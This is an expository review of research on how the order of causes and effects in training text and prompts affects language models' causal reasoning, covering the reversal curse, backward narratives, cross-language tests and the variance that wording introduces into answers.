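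Repetition strengthened the heuristic. With only 4,500 training scenarios, the gap between the two test orders was largest for the pairs that had appeared most often. Cause-first training at this scale gave 52.77% and 35.18% in the two tests, a much smaller gap than before, while effect-first training still gave 3.70% and 94.44%. The paper does not explain why the two training orders differed.

I would expect smaller gaps from ordinary yes/no questions, though Joshi and colleagues did not test their models with them. Their scoring method depends on which number the model predicts at the end of a sentence, and the training sentences taught it to predict that number. The question "Does event3 cause event7?" supplies both numbers, so the model only has to answer yes or no.

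### Mixing the two orders

Joshi and colleagues weakened the heuristic by training on versions of the dataset in which 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the sentences used the less common order. Even 10% or 20% shrank the gap between the two tests. The larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, still relied on order of mention much as the smallest one did.

I think so few sentences matter because they make the verb useful for prediction. In the cause-first dataset, "preceded", "happened before" and "occurred prior to" all mean the same thing, so a model can ignore them and predict just as well. Once some sentences say "followed", a sentence that opens with event7 could end in an earlier event or a later one, and the model needs the verb to predict which. Without such sentences, a larger model doesn't help, because using the verb wouldn't improve its predictions either.

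The mixing result also complicates the researchers' suggestion that real models learn the heuristic in their original training because ordinary text tends to name causes first. When the researchers searched the Pile, the effect came first about 39% of the time, far more often than the 10% or 20% that weakened the heuristic in the experiment. If mixing works the same way in natural text, training on it should give models at most a mild preference for cause-first wording.

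Despite the average, some of the 40 well-known relations in that search may appear almost entirely in one order, and less familiar relations may have only a few mentions, all in the same order. How often a relation appears does seem to matter. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that open models answered causal questions better when their training text mentioned the relation more often. A mild general preference, with stronger effects for a minority of pairs, would also fit the climate experiment, where the models' answers changed with grammatical voice but were far from depending on position alone.

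### The post hoc fallacy

With the orders mixed, the models could learn something from the verbs. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on sentences about time, place and counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. This is how often each copy drew the conclusion that the sentences supported:

| What the training text states | Correct conclusion | Model | Chance |
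|---|---|---|---|
| X came before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model trained on text about time usually inferred correctly that a later event did not cause an earlier one, but it also tended to infer that the earlier event caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the first for 71.29% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the three-option test, all three sizes of Llama 2 made the post hoc inference more often than chance, and the larger models made it more often than the smaller ones.

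Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the larger models did worse. People commit the fallacy too, and a writer who mentions that one thing preceded another often means to suggest that the first caused the second. A larger model may have learned this pattern better.

The test has a weakness, because it used only pairs in which X does cause Y. For such pairs, the paper counts "X causes Y" as accurate in the first experiment and as an error here. Both are reasonable, since the answer is true in the hidden graph but the training text doesn't justify it. A better test would use pairs in which X came first but did not cause Y. A model that committed the fallacy would answer "X causes Y" just as often for those pairs. If it gave that answer less often, it might be using another clue, such as how often the two events appear in the same scenario. The paper gives no figures for pairs of this kind.

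The researchers then tried to correct the fallacy by adding explicit statements, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", to training scenarios that could also give the events' order in time. When they tested the model on pairs of events that these statements didn't cover, it now chose "neither causes the other" more often than "X causes Y".

That is an improvement only in a limited sense. X did cause Y in all of these pairs, so the new answer was false, and the training text about them didn't justify it either. The test didn't offer the only justified answer, which was that order in time can't settle the question. The extra statements changed the model's default answer when it had no explicit information.

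### Place and counterfactuals

The 84.5% for place depends on the simplifying assumption that events in different locations don't cause one another, such as a storm in California and a flood in New York, the paper's example. Real events can break this rule, as when an earthquake causes a tsunami on a distant coast, but it holds within the invented world, and the model mostly applied it.

Order of mention interfered here too. When the sentences about place always named X first, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of unrelated pairs in a cause-first test and gave the correct answer for only 3%. But when the researchers scored the same model with both orders mixed, it was right 68% of the time. The model had the information about place, but testing it in one fixed order had hidden this.

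The counterfactual results are much weaker. The test apparently had 108 causal pairs, since every percentage the paper gives for them corresponds to a whole number out of 108. A model that guessed would usually score within about nine points of 33.3% on a test of that size, so 28.70% is indistinguishable from guessing. Larger models rose above chance on the statements that Y would still have happened, but they did not improve on the statements that Y would not have happened, which are the ones that show causation.

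Confusing sentences in the training text may explain some of the failure. In one example, event33 does not occur, event84 "has no other causes", and the question is whether event84 would still happen. The answer in the training text is yes. But "no other causes" implies that event33 was a cause, so event84 should not happen. I would be cautious about concluding from text like this that models can't learn from counterfactuals.

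Training on all three kinds of sentence together raised the share of causal pairs judged correctly from 28.70% to 63.88%. But the sentences about time push a model towards "X causes Y" even on their own, so many of those correct answers could be due to the post hoc fallacy rather than better causal judgment.

### The reversal curse

A year earlier, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described a simpler failure with much the same origin. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the question gave the description, as in the training sentences, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. It almost never did so for facts that the training text had stated with the name first, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

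The reversal curse is this failure to recall "B is A" after training on "A is B". The researchers also saw signs of it with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had identified, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This may be because text about famous people usually names the famous person first, but the explanation is tentative without access to GPT-4's training data.

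*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a correct reversal inverts the relation as well as swapping the names, so "X causes Y" becomes "Y is caused by X". A model that recognises only the original order misses this reversal, and it may then accept "X is caused by Y" because the names are in the familiar order. This was the mistake in the event experiment.

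Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on order with a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a given passage of training text would change the probability of a given output. They took the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various made-up training passages would help a model complete it with the name.

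Rewording a passage hardly changed its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the passage's influence. The remaining influence stayed the same when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it probably came from the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone. The model had apparently learned nothing about who was president from the reversed sentence.

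The effect also appeared in translation. In one example with a 52-billion-parameter model, a passage in which each English sentence was followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin task. When the Mandarin sentence came first in each pair, the influence fell to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause is the layered structure of these networks. The lower layers represent words the model has already read, and the upper layers work out the next word. Training on "George Washington was the first President" therefore changes what the lower layers store about Washington, but completing "The first President was" requires the upper layers to produce his name. They caution that influence functions are approximate and could miss other ways a model learns to generalise across word orders.

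The two kinds of experiment seem to give conflicting results on whether mixed orders help. Berglund and colleagues added facts about other people in both orders, hoping the model would learn that facts can be reversed, but this made no difference. Mixing did help in the event experiment, but there the program chose the order sentence by sentence, so the same pair of events could appear both ways round. The model may have learned each direction separately without learning the general rule.

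More recent work supports that reading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders nearly equalised forward and reverse accuracy. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained in ways that let them pass reversal tests. The models passed only if training had required them to predict each of the two names, and the network still seemed to store the two directions separately. If causal facts work the same way, a model that has learned in one wording that emissions cause acidification may have to learn it again in the other.

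### Recalling a fact and recognising it

The reversal curse has shrunk in newer models but has not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the name that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the name that comes first.

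The researchers wanted to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name after reading the original passage up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to answer consistently in both directions for 26% to 34% of them.

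GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. Letting it reason first cut this gap from about nine percentage points to two. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in a form that works both ways but have difficulty recalling it.

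A yes/no causal question resembles the multiple-choice version because it names both events, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either one. This suggests that the reversal curse should affect causal judgments less than questions like the one about Tom Cruise's mother. But choosing Oasis from a list of bands requires only knowing that Oasis and the Boardwalk go together, and the model can't use that kind of association to distinguish a true causal claim from its reverse. A model could therefore recognize the right answers in the Google study and still judge causal direction poorly.

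The study also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. Both phrasings of each question kept the same direction, so this result agrees with the Zorald Pfaff finding that rewording matters little if the order stays the same. However, the tests compared overall score distributions, so changes on individual questions could have cancelled out.

### Training text and prompts

The results from numbered events may not carry over to a chatbot's answers about topics like the climate. The event experiment used Llama 2, which is now several generations old, and a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Light fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation for order effects, since Berglund and colleagues cite a study that trained models from scratch and found the same failure to reverse facts. It is less clear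 whether the position heuristic would be as strong after full training.

The events' lack of content probably matters more. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact if it belonged to a larger body of related facts. A model that reads "birds include eagles" may be more likely to infer that eagles are birds if it has also read that eagles have wings. Event3 and event7 have almost no such connections, while emissions and acidification are linked to coral, shellfish and the chemistry of seawater. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much a model depends on order when it learns about real causes.

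A model can also handle a fact in its prompt quite differently from one it learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse study. When they put the whole dataset in the prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it on the same text, it got almost none right, though guessing among the four names offered would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, much as Llama 2 preferred familiar final numbers.

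Joshi and colleagues chose fine-tuning because they had in mind a model that learns from a large collection of medical journals and then answers questions about causes. Someone who pastes a single article into a chatbot is relying on a different ability, so the figures of 92.59% and 1.85% are weak evidence of how well that will work. Order can still matter in a prompt. Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that models locate facts in a prompt by their order of mention, and *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) reports that some models did worse on texts that put the effect before the cause.

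## Texts that report effects before their causes

Accident reports often begin with the damage and work back to what went wrong. If someone pastes one into a chatbot and asks whether a loose cable caused the fire, the model can answer by following the causal links stated in the text, whatever their order, without stored knowledge about cables. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using narratives that told the same kind of causal chain forwards and backwards. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*.

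### One chain, two stories

One of the chains runs from an art exhibition to a wine tasting to a charity fundraiser. GPT-4o wrote a backward story about it, which is shortened here and set beside a forward version made up for comparison:

- **Forwards.** The art exhibition drew a cultured crowd, which led to a wine tasting. The wine tasting attracted generous patrons, which led to a charity fundraiser.
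- **Backwards.** The charity fundraiser happened because the wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. The wine tasting happened because the art exhibition had drawn a cultured crowd.

Both stories state the same two causal links, and the prompt states that indirect causes count, so the answer to "Did the art exhibition cause the charity fundraiser?" should be yes for both.

The backward story tells the causal chain in reverse, starting with the last link, and each sentence names the effect before the cause. The researchers' instructions called for both changes, so a poor result could come from either one.

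To keep stored knowledge from affecting the results, the researchers had a model invent hundreds of distinct events, then randomly linked 4 to 20 of them into a chain for each story. The model wrote one sentence for each link and was told to make clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. This produced about 2,500 stories.

### Worse answers on backward stories

GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on backward ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. All four models date from 2024.

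Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor giving them worked examples fixed the problem, even though one example showed how to handle a backward story, in which oxygen rises because plants grow and plants grow because of rain.

Accuracy on the backward stories also tended to fall as the chains got longer. Longer chains contain more indirect questions, which may be part of the reason. A chain of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and only $n-1$ of them are neighbours whose link a single sentence states. The share of pairs that one sentence can settle is therefore

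$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

Directly linked events make up half the pairs in a chain of four events and a tenth of the pairs in a chain of 20. For the other pairs, the model has to combine links. Forward stories of the same length contain just as many indirect pairs, so the need to combine links can't by itself explain the gap between forward and reverse stories. But combining links may be harder when the text reports effects before causes.

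The models used more than position to judge cause. In a chain, one event in every pair causes the other, directly or indirectly, so a model that always chose the first event narrated as the cause would get every question about a backward story wrong. Yamin and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving exact numbers, but the plots' scale starts at 40%, so the models scored far above zero. If the questions covered both directions equally, a model could score 50% by always saying yes. The study doesn't report how often the models said yes, so it's hard to tell how many errors came from accepting reversed links and how many from missing true ones.

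The researchers also tested GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, and it did as well on backward stories as on forward ones. It made a few mistakes on forward stories, which several older models handled almost perfectly, and the researchers interpret these mistakes as a sign that it was reasoning instead of using a shortcut. The mistakes are weak evidence of that, since a model can make them for many reasons. But the results do show that not all language models do worse on backward stories.

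The researchers checked whether people could follow the invented stories by giving 150 of them to graduate students who had not worked on the study, with two students reading each one. (In the 2024 version, some of the paper's own authors did the checking.) Given the names of the events, the students wrote down the causal chain, and more than 98% of their answers were exactly right. The study doesn't report separate results for backward stories, but with so few errors overall, the students can't have found many of them confusing. However, the students reconstructed whole chains instead of answering yes/no questions, and the models were also good at reconstructing chains.

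### Writing out the causal graph

In the most informative part of the study, the model receives the story without the yes/no question and writes out the causal graph, here a single chain of all the events. A program then uses the chain to answer the question. If the model writes "art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser", the program answers yes to whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser and no to the reverse.

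For GPT-4o, this method was about 50% better than asking the model directly on backward stories, and it worked as well on those as on forward ones. The gain disappeared when the researchers gave the model both the story and its own graph before asking the question. The model's answers contradicted the chain it had written down, even though that chain was correct.

A model that answers incorrectly may still be able to work out the causal order. GPT-4o could extract the order from a backward story, but often failed to use it when answering a question about two of the events. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the graph forces the model to reason about the whole text, and that the model goes back to using the shortcut when it is given the story again.

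That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no model had to answer from its graph alone, without the story. Good answers from the graph alone would suggest that the story distracts models, while bad ones would suggest that models have trouble turning a list of events into a yes or a no.

The graph method also makes the task easier in a way unrelated to reasoning. In the CauseNet version of the prompt, used for stories based on real causal claims, the model gets the names of all the events and must arrange them in a single chain. Any two events in a chain are connected, so the model only has to decide which comes first, whereas a model answering a direct question can also deny that they are connected. Even a chain in random order would get half the pairs right on average.

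The researchers also tried stories with forks and colliders, where the events don't form a single chain. The models did somewhat worse on these than on chains, and extracting the graph did not significantly help with the CauseNet stories. Ordinary documents are harder still. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026) tested models on academic writing, and the best one averaged an F1 score of 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines the share of claimed links that are correct with the share of true links found.

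Order can also cause newer models to make mistakes when they write out a whole network of relations. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (October 2026) gave five models 360 short narratives and asked for the time relation between every pair of events. The study doesn't test causation, but its task resembles graph extraction. Each prompt also listed the events, so the researchers could separate the effect of list order from the effect of narration order.

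DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 91% to 92% of the pairs it answered when the list, the story or both put the earlier event first. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when both put the later event first, as usually happens with a flashback. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell to 71.1% in the same situation. When the list put the later event first, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was right only 37.5% or 23.2% of the time, depending on the order of the story. These are light, inexpensive models, so their makers' strongest systems may do better.

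The order in which a prompt lists events may therefore also affect the causal graph a model produces. Yamin and colleagues shuffled the list in their CauseNet prompt, so it did not consistently favour the wrong order. A prompt that lists events in the order of a story told backward, with effects before causes, might produce a worse graph.

### When the story contradicts stored knowledge

Besides the order of events, stored knowledge can also lead a model to a wrong answer. To test this separately, Yamin and colleagues used stories that reported causes before effects but contradicted what the models had learned. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness, which leads to improved cognitive function. Asked whether the stressful job led to increased happiness, a model should say yes if it relies on the story and no if it relies on stored knowledge. The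 models generally got the relation right only when it agreed with their stored knowledge.

The researchers then used CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They built chains of three to nine events from these claims, such as fatigue → accidents → injury, and turned the chains into stories. GPT-4o wrote new sentences for some stories, and the researchers made others by joining the original web sentences together.

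To find stories that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, the researchers asked it, without showing it a story, whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be atypical. They counted the pair as a conflict if the model answered no to the first question and yes to the second. One such pair was streambank erosion and higher prices. They collected 100 stories with conflicts and 100 without, all in forward order. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

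| Story and type of pair | Direct question | With step-by-step reasoning | From the extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Every story puts causes first, so order can't explain the drop from 90.9% to 52.1%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the model seems to rely heavily on stored knowledge and can't grasp the specific chains in the story. The second claim is too strong. In the conflicting pairs, the model had already denied that one event typically causes the other, but the story supports the link, so the correct answer is yes. A model that ignored the story would score close to zero. GPT-4o scored 52.1%, so the story changed its answer about half the time.

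Some of the remaining answers counted as errors may be correct. Joining sentences from different web pages can produce a causal chain whose links are connected only by a repeated word. One published example, a backward story, is meant to express the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. Its first sentence describes bullies who are angry about being rejected, while the next two are about rejected loan applications. A careful reader could deny that bankruptcy causes anger in this text. The stories GPT-4o wrote avoid most of this problem, so the fall from 99.8% to 67.2% is probably a better measure of how much stored knowledge interferes.

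The high scores from the extracted graphs are less surprising than they look, because the model only has to choose the direction of the chain, and the story makes that direction clear.

Larger models were no better at setting aside stored knowledge. In the invented stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on contradictions than the Llama models, possibly because they had learned from more text. With CauseNet, GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on conflicting pairs, but its accuracy started higher and dropped by more. According to the researchers, a model's reasoning ability mattered more than its size.

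The CauseNet results also help show whether order of narration or order of mention makes backward stories harder. The instructions for GPT-4o's backward CauseNet stories reversed the order of the links but didn't require each sentence to name the effect first. Many sentences in the published examples name the cause first, as in "Climate change is driving the rise in extreme weather events". GPT-4o still did worse on these stories than on forward ones. This suggests that order of narration can cause difficulty even when order of mention is normal, although the backward examples are also clumsier and quite repetitive.

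### Cause-first and effect-first sentences in two languages

If models learn their expectations about order from training text, the influence of order should differ between languages that arrange causes and effects differently. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BICAUSE, a set of 400 three-step causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. The paper describes effect-first sentences as common in English but rare in Chinese.

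One cause-first item reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The effect-first version describes the same events in reverse, from the aroma back to the toaster. In both versions, the model must complete a sentence about the final result of the toaster heating, and the correct answer is that aroma spreads.

Wang and colleagues concentrated on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. Effect-first wording lowered its accuracy slightly in English and by more than 14 percentage points in Chinese, as the researchers had expected. They concluded that the model had absorbed each language's habits and applied the Chinese ones too rigidly. But they also tested other models, and the pattern mostly disappears in the larger ones:

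| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |

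All four larger Qwen models did better in Chinese when the effect came first. Mistral-7B followed the predicted pattern, but Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern in English, scoring 27.0% on cause-first chains and 63.8% on effect-first ones. Wang and colleagues say, based partly on which words the models attend to, that their conclusion holds across models, but the accuracy figures don't support a general disadvantage for Chinese.

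A preference for recent words could also explain the drops that did occur. The question always asks for the final effect, which appears right before the question in the cause-first version and furthest from it in the effect-first version. A model with this preference would do worse on effect-first chains even if it had no tendency to treat events mentioned first as causes. Asking for the original cause in half of the questions would separate the two explanations.

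BICAUSE and the stories by Yamin and colleagues both state the causal links in the prompt, but their chains differ in length. A BICAUSE chain has three short clauses, and a model of modest size can handle it in either order. The stories had chains of up to 20 events, and accuracy fell most on the longest ones. Text length therefore probably affects whether order lowers accuracy, though no study has varied length and language together.

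### Order effects in logic and mathematics

Order also affects tasks that have nothing to do with cause and effect, so the trouble with backward stories is less likely to come only from an assumption that causes precede effects. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, shuffled the premises of logic problems. For example, a model might have to derive D from A using the rules "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D". The rules are equally true in any order, but the models of that time did best when the order matched the steps of the proof. Other orders lowered performance by over 30%. Accuracy also dropped significantly on R-GSM, a set of reordered school mathematics problems.

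A backward causal story has the same awkward structure. To connect the art exhibition to the fundraiser, a model that starts from the exhibition has to use the second sentence before the first. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from using the sentences out of order rather than from an assumption about causes. If so, asking the model to work back from the fundraiser should make the backward story easier. Yamin and colleagues didn't test this.

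Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) developed this idea with somewhat newer models in *The Curse of Verbalization*. They took mathematics problems that gave the facts in a different order from the one the solution uses. They had GPT-4o rewrite each problem twice, once with the facts in solution order and once in the opposite order. Putting the facts in solution order generally raised accuracy for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for DeepSeek-R1 were less clear, and differed only marginally when the researchers used the majority answer over several attempts.

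Reversing the order hurt the models' performance less than the theory might suggest, and in two cases they did slightly better on the reversed problems than on the originals. The solution order may also have helped partly by hinting at how to solve the problem, since it lists the facts in the order in which to use them.

The researchers believe that models learn from human text to process information in the order they receive it. To measure this habit, they gave 12 models nonsense problems containing made-up words such as "plumbus" and "chumble", then scored how much each response changed the order of these words, with 0 meaning no change. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.425 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 0.788. Models that reordered more tended to rank better on a public leaderboard, with correlations of magnitude 0.87 for coding and 0.85 for mathematics. Results from 12 models can't establish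 that flexibility causes good reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked well despite a fairly low score of 0.559.

Zhou and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles the graph experiment. They told three open models to put the facts in the right order before solving the problem. On a set of competition problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 38.9% to 42.6%, lowered Mixtral's from 29.6% to 24.1%, and left Gemma 3's unchanged at 59.3%. As with the causal stories, adding a well-ordered version did not reliably help while the original was still in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the original order has already influenced the model's internal processing by the time it reorders the facts.

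The order of inputs can slightly affect a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the task. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked GPT-4o whether two sentences meant the same thing, and swapping the sentences lowered its F1 score from 0.74 to 0.72. This general sensitivity to order may explain some of the change in any reordering experiment. The 0.02 drop is far smaller than the drop on backward causal stories, but a causal study could measure this sensitivity by reordering sentences about unrelated events.

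### Comparison with people

Chen and colleagues note that people also find some premise orders easier, but they describe language models as much more susceptible to order. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a closer resemblance between models and people. Reversing the premises of logic questions that tend to produce fallacies led most of the models to commit significantly fewer of them, an effect psychologists have often seen in people.

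Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that people and models can have opposite biases toward early or late evidence. In people, the bias can depend on whether they update their opinion as they go along or only at the end. Many models departed from the human pattern. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, the reverse of the result for GPT-5 Thinking on the backward stories. The two results are compatible because weighing several pieces of evidence is a different task from following a chain stated in the text.

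*Bias by Necessity* (2026) goes further and offers a mathematical proof that language models which process each word using only the words before it must depend on order to some degree. Removing this dependence exactly would take computation that grows factorially with the number of items. The relevant factor is 24 for 4 items and about 3.6 million for 10. Two experiments with 464 people in total supported the paper's predictions about similar biases in human judgment, including that a load on working memory makes people give more weight to early information.

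The proof doesn't imply that order must change a model's causal judgments, because a different order can shift the margin between yes and no without flipping the answer. GPT-5 Thinking presumably still depends on order in the sense of the proof, yet it did about equally well on forward and backward stories.

None of these comparisons tested people on causal stories told both forward and backward with the yes/no questions that the models answered. The students who reconstructed the chains could reread the stories and had a list of the events. Blything and Cain found that children understand sentences better when events are mentioned in the order they happened, so adults might also be slower or less accurate on a backward story with 20 events. Giving people the same stories and questions as the models would show how much of the models' difficulty people share.

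## Why consistent, confident answers can still change with the wording

Someone who doubts a model's causal judgment can ask the same question again, ask how sure it is, or look at the probability it gave its answer. These checks can reveal that a model is guessing, but they all keep the wording the same, so they can't show whether the answer depends on it.

### Four things called consistency or confidence

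Researchers use "consistent" and "confident" for at least four measurements:

| Measurement | How to get it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | Ask a model whether causal links it generated are real | It endorses its own output |
| Repeat consistency | Run the identical prompt several times | Random sampling rarely changes the answer |
| Probability | Read off the probability of the answer given | This prompt strongly favours one answer |
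| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write how sure it is, for example as a percentage | The model reports that it is sure |

"Self-consistency" usually means agreement between samples of one prompt, as in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), but Allein and colleagues use the term for self-agreement.

How consistently a model repeats an answer is closely related to the probability it assigns to that answer. If a model that answers directly gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, ordinary sampling will produce "yes" in about 97 runs out of 100. A model that reasons first may write different reasoning each time, so measuring how often it answers "yes" requires repeated runs.

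A low score on either measure is a warning, because an answer with a margin near zero flips easily. A high score means the margin is large for one wording, but it doesn't measure how far a different wording would move that margin.

### Whether models agree with their own causal claims

Allein and colleagues called their models "self-consistent and confident" because the models endorsed most of their own causal links, but a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score on this test.

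*Nuance Matters* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models for self-agreement with a task in which always answering yes doesn't help. It uses 1,970 cause-and-effect pairs whose link can strengthen or weaken with circumstances, such as closer global economic integration widening income gaps. For each pair, a model received one circumstance that supports the link and one that undermines it, then wrote two weaker and two stronger versions of each. The same model then had to rank the resulting ten statements, which had a known order from the strongest objection to the strongest support.

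The researchers compared the two orders with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means identical orders, and random ranking averages 0. Here are the results for some of the 21 models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Tau among supporting statements | Tau among opposing statements | Supporting ranked above opposing | Tau for all ten |
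|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.07 | 0.05 | 75.0% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.34 | 88.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.23 | 96.4% | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 88.5% | 0.66 |
| Random order | 0.00 | 0.01 | 49.6% | −0.01 |

GPT-4o could nearly always tell support from opposition, but it was much worse at judging strength. Its tau of 0.32 means it put about 66% of pairs of supporting statements in the order it had written them, compared with 50% for random ranking.

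The overall scores overstate how well the models rank statements within each group. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and 25 of those pairs contain one supporting and one opposing statement. A model that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked the statements within each group at random would average 25/45, or 0.56. Most of GPT-4o's score of 0.64 therefore comes from separating supporting statements from opposing ones.

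Some of the disagreements may not be mistakes, since two statements written as "stronger" and "strongest" can be almost equally strong. The test also kept the ranking instructions the same, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model's ranking stays the same when those instructions are reworded.

### Two settled answers that contradict each other

Suppose a model reads an accident report and answers one of two questions. It says yes with probability 0.97 to "Did the loose cable cause the fire?" and with probability 0.08 to "Was the fire caused by the loose cable?" Both questions are about one particular fire, so they should get the same answer.

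In this invented and extreme example, someone who asked only one of the questions would see nothing wrong. Two runs of the active question would agree 94% of the time, and two runs of the passive question would agree 85% of the time, but one run of each would agree only 11% of the time.

Variance gives a way to measure how much of the variation in the answers comes from the wording. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let $p_w$ be the probability of a yes under wording $w$. If there are $n$ equally common wordings and $\bar p$ is the average of their probabilities, then

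$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

For the two questions about the fire, the average probability is 0.525, which gives:

| Part of the variance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within wordings | (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 2 | 0.051 |
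| Between wordings | (0.445² + 0.445²) / 2 | 0.198 |
| Total | 0.525 × 0.475 | 0.249 |

About 79% of the variance is between wordings, so repeating a single prompt, however many times, can't reveal any of it.

The equation is a case of the law of total variance, which holds for any numerical answer $Y$ and any way of choosing the wording $W$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid W)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W]\big)$$

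The share of variance between the wordings depends on how often people use each one. If nine people in ten asked the active question, the share would fall from 79% to 68%, even with the same model.

Measuring how wording affects a real model's answers requires running each wording several times. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with only one run per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

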